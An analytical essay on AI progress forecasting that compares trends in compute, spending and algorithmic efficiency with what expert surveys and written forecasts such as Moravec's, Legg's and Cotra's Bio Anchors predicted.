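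The time-horizon scale may exaggerate the speed-up in 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a slightly better model can cross most of that range. On the newer tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025. Much of that rise fell within the 2 to 30 minute range.

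The horizon then rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The scale can't explain this growth, because all of it lies above the easy stretch. It implies a doubling about every 113 days, which is slower than METR's 89 days since 2024 and close to the 3.6 months in the November update, but still much faster than the long-run rate.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also rose faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before, according to Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such a change was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. For the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictor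 was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

### Did reasoning training cause it?

The pattern across subjects is evidence that reasoning training caused the speed-up. All three measures that showed a speed-up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML, uses unusual machine-learning problems and showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts per problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for that setting. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

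METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the same explanation only loosely, because they show that models are weaker at judgment but not how quickly their judgment is improving.

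However, the fitted break in the Capabilities Index comes about five months before o1's release. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines, so progress may have sped up gradually. Within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute and introduced models that write out their reasoning, so the trend data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

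The size of the change suggests that gains from reasoning continued after the first reasoning models. When Epoch AI separates reasoning models from other models, the Capabilities Index rises by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared. If training compute grew fivefold a year and better methods multiplied its effect by three, each tenfold increase in effective compute was worth about 5 points. A single tenfold gain from reasoning training would then add 5 points. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, 8 more than before, so the extra progress would have exceeded 5 points in under eight months. The obvious candidates for the further gains are more reasoning training and more inference compute.

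METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

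To double the pace of overall progress while compute grows at the same rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The rates given earlier lead to a similar number. Each year, compute grows fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) and methods add a tenfold gain (1.0), for a total of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Doubling that total to 3.4 with the same growth in compute would take 2.7 orders of magnitude from methods instead of 1.0.

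This second acceleration is not yet obvious in public models. Their time horizons doubled about every 113 days during 2025, and the November 2026 figure is about 110 days. Mowshowitz notes that the faster pace becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The 2024 change therefore needs its own explanation, and the best available is reasoning training, together with the inference compute that makes it useful. Reasoning training probably explains much of the faster progress in mathematics and programming, but there is little evidence that it does the same for other kinds of work.

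### How far reinforcement learning can grow

Reasoning training began as a small share of total training compute, which left room for fast growth. If it uses 2% as much compute as pre-training, a developer can expand it 50-fold before the two are equal, and total compute only about doubles. After that, doubling reasoning training again increases the total by half. Reasoning training can then grow only about as fast as the total compute budget.

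Developers seldom publish this share, but outsiders can see some of the shift. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse.

More reinforcement learning has not produced sudden leaps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring time horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

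The early-2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. That doesn't refute the argument, since AI-assisted research could be offsetting smaller returns from reinforcement learning.

### Gains that no amount of compute would match

All the multiples above assume that a model without the improvement could catch up with enough training compute. Steven Byrnes doubts this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and puts RLHF, reasoning, the ability to handle images and sound, and tools in a separate category of changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

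On mathematics and science tests, the gain from reasoning training can be roughly measured by how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match it, since ordinary models also improve on those tests as their compute grows. The result depends on how long the reasoning model may think, so it is more a curve than a single number. The estimate is still good enough to show that a tenfold gain in compute is plausible and a 10,000-fold gain is not.

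Even there, the equivalent training run may be impossible in practice. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. If a developer added model-generated text to make up the shortfall, the old relationship between compute and scores would probably no longer hold.

Byrnes's objection is much stronger for RLHF. The preference score hardly rises with model size, so the estimated gain can be 520 or 3,900 depending on one factor in the calculation. The objection is stronger still for tools and scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searches for a chemical procedure, writes code for laboratory equipment and carries out the synthesis. A language model alone cannot operate the equipment, however long it is trained, so they give no compute-equivalent gain for such systems. Likewise, training on more text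 would not let a model without image input read an X-ray.

A general term for algorithmic progress in a forecast can cover reasoning training, at least on tests where ordinary models were already improving. But a forecaster who expected an agent that runs laboratory equipment had to include that ability separately, because no rate of improvement in training efficiency leads to one.

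## What surveys and written forecasts named in advance

AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in October 2012. The following month, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began asking AI experts which lines of research would lead to machines that could do most human jobs. They sent out the last questionnaires in May 2013, so the answers show what experts expected just as neural networks were beginning to dominate the field.

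### A poll taken just after AlexNet

About 170 of 550 people replied, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Of these, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, and 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI. Another 29 were among the 100 most cited AI authors, and 26 belonged to a Greek professional association. Respondents saw 17 options and could tick as many as they liked. The ten most popular were these:

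| Research approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| AI with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods still unknown to anyone | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Methods modelled on evolution | 29.0% |

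Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets were the three ingredients of AlexNet, and they remain the core of today's leading systems. All three were on the list, but three options about how minds and brains work ranked above them. The percentages add up to 474%, so the average respondent ticked 4.7 options, and random ticking at that rate would have given each option about 28%. The three ingredients scored only 8 to 12 points above that. The table doesn't show how many people ticked all three ingredients, which would have been the best sign that someone expected what happened.

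The poll is rough evidence, partly because Müller and Bostrom asked this question mainly to get people thinking before they gave dates. They call the options "an eclectic mix drawn from many sources". Some people also seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to the goal, yet only seven said there would never be an even chance of reaching it. The results also depended on who replied. In the AGI group, 46% selected whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, while none of the most cited authors did.

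No one can fully score the answers yet, because the question was about what would contribute to human-level AI, and cognitive science might still do so even though it has contributed little to current language models. The poll also had no option for other drivers such as larger budgets, reinforcement learning or learning from human feedback, so we can't tell whether respondents would have chosen them.

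### What a third meant by "unknown"

The respondents who ticked "unknown" were right, at least literally. The attention mechanism first appeared in a translation system in 2014, and the transformer and the basic technique of RLHF followed in 2017. But the transformer is a neural network, so respondents who ticked the box for neural networks could also say they predicted it.

The main problem with the "unknown" box is that it doesn't record how large a gain the respondent expected. Someone expecting a new method to double efficiency would have ticked the same box as someone expecting a millionfold gain. A forecaster therefore gets no credit for ticking it, just as they would get none for a trend term with no rate.

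There is also little sign that the answer affected anyone's forecast. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, even though a person who thinks human-level AI depends on a method nobody has invented has a reason to give later dates, or at least a wider range.

The other two-thirds may not have been confident that known methods would be enough. The question was what might contribute most, so a respondent could have expected important surprises and still left the box empty.

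### How much researchers thought each input mattered

The research group AI Impacts later asked a more precise question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers to imagine that the previous decade had gone differently in one respect, such as half as much funding, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. Each person answered three of five versions, chosen at random, and each version got between 59 and 71 answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions. The median answers were:

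| Change to the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the work on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50% | 50% |

The hardware and algorithm answers are larger than they look. The hardware question reduces the fall in cost from 20-fold to 5-fold, or from 1.3 orders of magnitude to 0.7, which removes 46% of the improvement. If cheaper hardware had caused all AI progress, with each order of magnitude adding the same amount, progress would have been 46% lower. The median respondent thought the loss would be at least that large. Likewise, if algorithms had caused all AI progress, we would expect halving algorithmic progress to produce a 50% loss.

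The two factors can't each be the sole cause. If their contributions simply added up, the losses from the two questions could total no more than 50%, but the medians total 100% in 2016 and 110% in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so the medians needn't fit together exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a twofold gap.

Respondents may instead have thought of progress as roughly the product of hardware and algorithms, so that halving either would halve progress. That would match the interactions between drivers described earlier. They may also have misread the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% and 100% in the 2023 round.

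Grace and colleagues show the 2023 answers in a chart but don't state the medians. Hardware cost was again the most important input, while algorithms fell from joint first in 2016 to joint last with researcher effort. The answers were still fairly even across the five inputs, and Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

These answers show that by 2016 the field gave substantial weight to all the broad drivers, but they are judgments about the past, so they aren't evidence of foresight. The main gap is the size of the changes. Spending on training runs has grown more than a thousandfold per decade, and we can't work out the effect of such an increase from guesses about halving a budget.

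### Moravec's cheap computers

Written forecasts contain more reasoning than polls, and the first driver of AI progress to appear in them was hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, which detects edges and movement much as a robot's vision program does. Matching the retina's output took about 1 billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec put its power at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. Extending the trend in computer prices, Moravec expected machines of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

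The hardware price in this forecast was right to within a factor of a few. At the chip speeds and prices given earlier, $1,000 bought nearly 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> 16-bit operations a second by the end of 2025, though these operations are simpler than the instructions Moravec had in mind.

Moravec's forecast had no separate term for better algorithms, because he thought AI programs improved at about the same pace as the computers available to researchers. It also left out the growth in budgets. Moravec argued that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars would be wasted on work that any human could do, and that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable."

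This was an odd conclusion given the rest of the essay. Moravec showed that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about one million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because the money spent on each machine fell as fast as the hardware improved. Chess was an exception. Computer companies lent their best machines, and programs reached world-champion level in 1997. Moravec also pointed out that robots can copy what one machine has learned, so one expensive training run can pay for itself through millions of users. Both observations suggest that developers would spend heavily once AI looked promising.

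By the earlier estimates, training Grok 4 in three months would have required about 160,000 H100s, worth $4.8 billion. That is 240 times the $20 million that Moravec thought was too much.

If we correct the forecast to use the true growth of spending, it puts the arrival of human-level AI well before 2018, which is much too early. In 2018 the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. At 2016 prices, $5 million of Nvidia's P100 chips could do about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the brain.

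Moravec's other error was to set a threshold that covers running a mind but leaves out most of the computing needed to train one. At 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, Grok 4's training run would take about 160,000 years. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but even those would need 160 years. His forecast of affordable human-level machines in the 2020s looks reasonable today partly because he underestimated both the money available and the computing required.

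Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* also relied on the falling price of computing. Kurzweil expected the rate of improvement to rise and thought brain scans would reveal the algorithms that AI needed. Neither has been a major driver of progress so far. Price-performance has improved by 30% to 50% a year, slower than the yearly doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s, and researchers developed the transformer without using brain scans.

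### Legg's search for algorithms

Shane Legg, who cofounded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar hardware trends. In a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he argued that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms."

Legg named several factors that later proved important. One, named three years before AlexNet, was the GPU. A recent paper had found that graphics cards made training about 100 times faster for deep belief networks, an early type of neural network with many layers. Another was reinforcement learning, which many people had told Legg was irrelevant to general AI. Legg noted that the brain uses it and expected neuroscientists to have a good understanding of it within ten years.

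Legg also expected some mixture of deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, slow feature analysis and similar methods to do the job of the brain's cortex by about 2019. Leading systems now seldom use any of these methods. This part of the forecast is best treated as a trend term, because it required one of several research programmes to succeed within a decade, but not any particular one.

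Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, summarised a talk in which Legg also predicted that many groups would be building brain-like AI by the early 2020s, and that those with promising results "will be granted access to the super-computers of the time", each capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

This is close to what happened. Early results led companies to pay for far larger training runs, though the companies mostly built their own machines. Legg's forecast, unlike Moravec's, described how better methods would lead to more compute. But it gave no figure for how much the compute used in a single training run would grow, and it left out the largest source of training data, the text on the web.

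### Grace on algorithms, Bostrom on routes

Grace's 2013 study is the only early source that quantifies algorithmic progress. Its ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains came mostly from chess, Go, physics simulations and mathematical problems, so applying it to neural networks meant extrapolating from other fields. Grace treated machine learning separately and concluded that many areas were making "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, although some vision tasks had recently improved faster.

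The evidence on machine learning suggested slow progress. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist Grace quotes, had written in a 2012 paper that software for language and vision tends to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Another researcher thought speech recognition was approaching an error rate of 20% to 50% in ordinary conversation. Grace warned that percentages can mislead, because one more percentage point of accuracy may be worth much more at 90% than at 30%. AI Impacts later added a note that machine learning had progressed faster since the study.

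The same study contains a good early account of why AlexNet won. In a 2013 email, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, credited a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", a large training set and eight months of trying out tricks. LeCun had developed this type of network long before. A reader could have concluded from this that old methods with much more compute and data would do well elsewhere. Grace presented the email as one anecdote about jumps in progress and didn't build on it in the study's summary.

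Well before the poll, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers many more possibilities, including brain emulation and the biological enhancement of people. When discussing how fast a machine might improve, Bostrom distinguishes between hardware, algorithms and content (the machine's stored knowledge and skills).

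Bostrom also considers a machine that becomes able to read and then quickly absorbs what people have written. Language models instead learned to read by training on that text. His book names the main drivers of progress but gives no growth rates for them, and its list of routes is so broad that it would cover almost any source of progress.

### The first measurement of training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, or roughly tenfold a year. They named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI but measured only compute, because the other two were hard to track. Most of the growth came from developers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

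OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years and said it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue". In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of AI experts, the median respondent gave the trend more than a 75% chance of continuing for ten years.

Growth in training computation has fallen far short of the predicted tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from late 2017, took about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. At the predicted rate, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used nearly 10<sup>31</sup>. Grok 4 used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, less than a ten-thousandth of that. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of computation for its time, which makes later growth look slower, but even the fivefold annual growth measured for language models since 2020 is half the predicted rate.

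Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long the compute used in the largest projects could keep growing so quickly. According to the summary in *On AI and Compute*, Carey argued that it was growing 4 to 12 times faster than the compute a dollar could buy, so even companies the size of Google and Amazon would soon be unable to keep up.

A guest post for AI Impacts raised a different objection. If compute had been growing much faster than people thought, the progress they had seen had taken more compute than they realized, and each increase must have contributed less than they believed. Discovering that a driver is growing quickly therefore justifies a faster forecast only if the driver is expected to keep up that pace and people had not already counted its effects in the trend.

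The transformer appears in OpenAI's analysis only in an appendix of interesting results that needed little compute. Training it took about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. Amodei and Hernandez didn't single it out as the design that would use the growing compute budgets.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay written shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that fairly simple networks would keep acquiring new abilities if developers trained larger ones on more data, and that GPT-3 cost little compared with the world's other big projects. Branwen gave more weight to scale than nearly anyone else did at the time, and results over the next few years largely supported the argument. By 2020, though, developers were already using the transformer, web-scale text and large budgets, so much less remained to foresee than in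 2012.

### Which drivers the forecasts covered

| Forecast | Named | Aggregated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheaper hardware, learning from large training sets | Algorithms, assumed to keep pace with hardware | Large research budgets, which Moravec considered and rejected |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Cheaper hardware, brain scanning | Algorithms learned from the brain | Rapid growth in spending on single training runs |
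| Legg, 2009 | GPUs, deep networks, reinforcement learning, access to supercomputers | Progress in several rival learning methods | Text from the web |
| Grace, 2013 | Hardware, training data | Algorithms, at 50% to 100% of hardware's contribution | Larger training budgets before human-level AI |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Hardware, algorithms, stored knowledge, brain emulation | No trend term with a rate | Training on text as the way to learn language |
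| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | Compute, spending, parallel chips, data, algorithms | No rate for data or algorithms | Gains from post-training |
| Branwen, 2020 | Larger models, data, compute, spending | Improvements in architecture | Reasoning training as a main source of gains |

Every row of the table includes cheaper hardware, which supplied only about a fifth of the growth in training compute. Higher spending supplied more than half, but early forecasters mostly ignored it, ruled it out or did not quantify it. When Amodei and Hernandez measured it, they found a trend too steep to last. Within a few years, then, forecasters could go from underestimating spending growth to overestimating it.

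Training on human feedback is the clearest omission. Legg and Amodei both coauthored the 2017 paper that set out the basic technique, yet Amodei's 2018 analysis didn't mention it as a source of future progress. People can evidently invent a technique without knowing how much it will matter. Reasoning training is a similar case. Legg listed reinforcement learning 15 years before OpenAI released o1, but he didn't suggest that rewarding correct answers would improve a language model.

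Most of these texts can't be tested by substituting the actual growth of each driver, because they don't specify how much progress a given amount of growth should produce. Moravec's text can be tested this way, and doing so revealed a second error that wasn't apparent from the original date. Cotra's 2020 report can be checked much more fully because it assigned numbers to hardware, spending and algorithms.

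### Hindsight and forgotten forecasters

It is easy to read too much foresight into old texts. Moravec wrote in 1998 that large computers would "process large training sets under careful human supervision" and distil the results into efficient programs. The passage describes how a factory might prepare software for robots. A generous reader could find pre-training, RLHF and distillation in it, but nothing there would have led someone in 1998 to expect a chatbot trained on web pages. Legg's hope for generative models that handle sequences is just as open to interpretation. It fits the transformer, but it fits the methods Legg listed even better.

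One way to guard against this is to ask what the passage ruled out. Moravec's claim that nobody would devote a $20 million machine to AI was a real prediction, but wrong, because it ruled out most of what companies did after 2018. A statement that better learning algorithms will be important deserves little credit, even though it turned out to be true, because it rules out almost nothing.

The choice of texts creates a second bias. People still read Moravec, Legg and Branwen largely because hardware, learning and scale turned out to matter, but others were equally sure of different drivers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field still needed the theoretical work of two Newtons and three Einsteins. If a few such breakthroughs had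 produced today's systems on ordinary computers, people would now credit McCarthy's forecast and say Moravec had overrated hardware.

A commenter on Legg's 2009 post asked why other people with similar knowledge disagreed so strongly with its dates. Legg replied that the few people who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that there was quite likely a selection bias in whom he had asked.

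Polls reduce the second bias because they count everyone who answers, including those who turn out to be wrong, but their results still depend on who gets asked. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, notes that most early surveys polled enthusiasts for human-level AI, people who weren't AI scientists, or groups chosen by no objective standard. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied about two-thirds of their respondents. They pressed 28 people who had ignored the questionnaire and got three replies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire a waste of time.

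Even so, the poll is a better guide to what the field expected than any collection of famous predictions, because it recorded experts' answers before anyone knew which would look good. A few months after AlexNet's victory, six in ten of those experts did not tick neural networks.

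## The Bio Anchors forecast checked against the record

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, assigned a growth rate to each driver, so we can compare each rate with later measurements. Her median estimate for when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. We can't check the 2050 estimate yet, but we now have several years of data on the inputs.

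### How the model works

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the two halves of the calculation, then compares them with forecasts from a tournament. The first half estimates how much compute training transformative AI would take with 2020 methods. The second estimates when that much compute will be available, based on the price of computing, the money developers will spend and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

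Nobody knows the first number, so Cotra guessed it from several biological comparisons, the "anchors". The main ones start from the brain. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra supposed a human-level model would do about 10<sup>16</sup> operations for each second of thinking. At roughly 10 operations per weight, it would have 10<sup>15</sup> weights. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes the formula for training compute, which multiplies the operations per second by the number of training examples and by the horizon, the length of each example in seconds. The number of examples grows with the number of weights.

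Suppose the model needs one example per weight. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>31</sup> operations. If the model can only learn from tasks that last a year, or about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, training takes 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations. Cotra assigned some probability to short, medium and long horizons, and to stranger anchors. The highest anchor counted all the computing that animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Alexander puts the middle of the combined estimate about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, which took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train.

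For the second half, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of a leading economy's output, and the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an improvement of about 30% a year.

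These rates multiply to 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3, or about 2.4-fold growth in effective compute a year. That is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 31 years, until 2051. The real model used probability distributions, with faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later, but this rough calculation comes close to its median.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events in the world.

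### Davidson's successor model

Bio Anchors had no term for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson, who also led the survey of post-training improvements, added one in 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his model treats all algorithmic progress as a multiplier on physical compute and assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes abilities as rising continuously with more compute and better algorithms.

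Growth rates in this model depend partly on its other parts. Money and researchers go into hardware and software research, and each doubling of software research effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. As AI systems become able to do more of the research, they add to this effort, and once they can do enough paid work, investors put in much more money. Davidson assumed that automating all work would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2022 algorithms. An AI system able to do 1% of tasks would need about a millionth of that.

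Alexander says this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The default settings of the online version give full automation of the economy in about 2040.

### The report card

In *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox (2025) replaced Davidson's growth rates with measurements from Epoch AI. The table compares those measurements with Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts. All figures are yearly multiples, and Cotra's are her rates for the years after 2025.

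| Term | Cotra | Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 | Slow growth | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 2.5 | About 12 |

Davidson's 1.9-fold annual growth in physical compute comes from three settings that Crox lists: yearly growth of 19% in the share of world output spent on chips, 55% in the share of chips used for training, and 3% in the economy. The 55% applies only until training uses a tenth of all chips, around 2029. After that, physical compute grows by about a quarter each year.

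Alexander judges that both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices. That is fair for Cotra's price term, which lies just under the measured range, but generous on spending, since growth of 2.5-fold a year compounds to 98-fold in five years and 1.9-fold compounds to only 25-fold. Davidson's default settings also made chips improve much more slowly than they actually did, and Crox had to raise the growth in hardware research from 1% a year to 14%.

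Neither forecaster had a separate term for longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to run length. Whether the forecasts missed this factor depends on what "spending" means. If it means money spent on chips and data centres, as Alexander uses the word, the forecasts left out run length. Cotra's term was the cost of a single training run, which rises with the run's length, so it already includes the effect of longer runs.

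The distinction matters more for the years ahead, because run length can't keep growing. In this analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests runs might get shorter, because discoveries have been coming faster. A forecaster who now adds the missing term at its historical rate would probably overshoot.

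### The size of the error

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, but it got 10.7 times better. That is 0.56 orders of magnitude a year against 1.03, so the forecast growth was 54% of the actual growth. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold a year adds 0.36 orders of magnitude, which is 77% of the difference.

The 3.6 looks like a mistake. The same essay also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical compute, and multiplying that by threefold algorithmic progress gives the 10.7, apart from rounding. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to 2.4 and Davidson's to about 2.5. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would also cover twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, about a decade before the median Alexander reports for Cotra.

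With Crox's figures, forecast growth is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year and measured growth is 1.08, so the model captured 37% of the growth. Algorithmic progress then explains 53% of the gap and physical compute the other 47%, a more even split than Alexander suggests.

A different comparison is kinder to Cotra. Her assumptions for 2025 give a largest training run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. For a forecast made five years earlier, during which training compute grew more than a thousandfold, that is remarkably accurate. Some of it was luck. By the earlier estimates, the chip time for Grok 4 was worth $300 million to $530 million, so the run cost less than Cotra expected and each dollar bought two to four times as much. (Servers and electricity would narrow both differences.)

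Algorithms account for nearly all of the forecast's error up to 2025. Cotra's rate of 30% progress a year compounds to 3.7-fold over five years, while threefold progress a year compounds to 243-fold. That is an error of 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.1 for physical compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, her forecast captured about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute over that period. The spending growth she forecast for later years is well below the recent trend, but most of those years have not happened yet.

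All of these shares depend on the measured rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times between six and eight months, which supports a rate of three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's recalculated interval starts at 1.5-fold a year, while MIRI estimated 16- to 60-fold for catch-up progress. The table repeats the comparison with Davidson's model, holding the measured growth of physical compute at fourfold a year.

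| True rate of algorithmic progress | Share of growth that Davidson's settings captured | Share of the gap due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 51% | 16% |
| 3-fold a year | 37% | 53% |
| 10-fold a year | 25% | 74% |

If the lowest figure were right, the algorithm term would be nearly correct, and the main error would be in spending and chips. Cotra would have overestimated algorithmic progress if Whitfill's full correction held, at about 12% a year. The middle row is the most reasonable estimate, but it is too uncertain to give to two significant figures.

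### Correcting the forecast

Putting Crox's measured growth rates into Davidson's model moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> operations to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, a factor of 5,000. Alexander says that the model gives AGI in 2030 with the measured growth rates, but that date also depends on the lower training requirement.

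That second change rests on a judgement about what AI could already do. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10<sup>27</sup> effective operations and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's curve then shows how many more effective operations further automation would take. The evidence for the 2.5% was suggestive at best. In one set of METR's research tasks, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored about as well as human researchers who had four hours. Crox admits that the figure is hard to ground in data, and also tried 1% and 10%.

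With both changes, the online model gives a date of late 2028. Crox's three scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. Growth slows in the central and conservative scenarios and continues at current rates in the aggressive one. Crox attributes about half of the total shift to the measured growth rates and the other half to replacing the biological side of the calculation with an estimate based on current AI systems.

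In Davidson's model, research effort drives software progress, and effort grows 18% a year by default. To correct the algorithm term, Crox kept the returns to research fixed and raised the growth in effort to 140% a year. Crox chose that figure to reproduce the measured progress of about 3x a year (2.4<sup>1.25</sup> ≈ 3), not from a count of researchers or experiments. The correction therefore shows that the structure of Davidson's model can fit the observed rate once that rate is known, but not that a better-informed user in 2023 would have predicted it.

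### Why the algorithm term was too low

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the forecast. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a halving time of 16 months. She also cited a finding that the running time of commercial software for a class of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. She didn't examine Grace's 2013 study in detail, but a colleague who knew it thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

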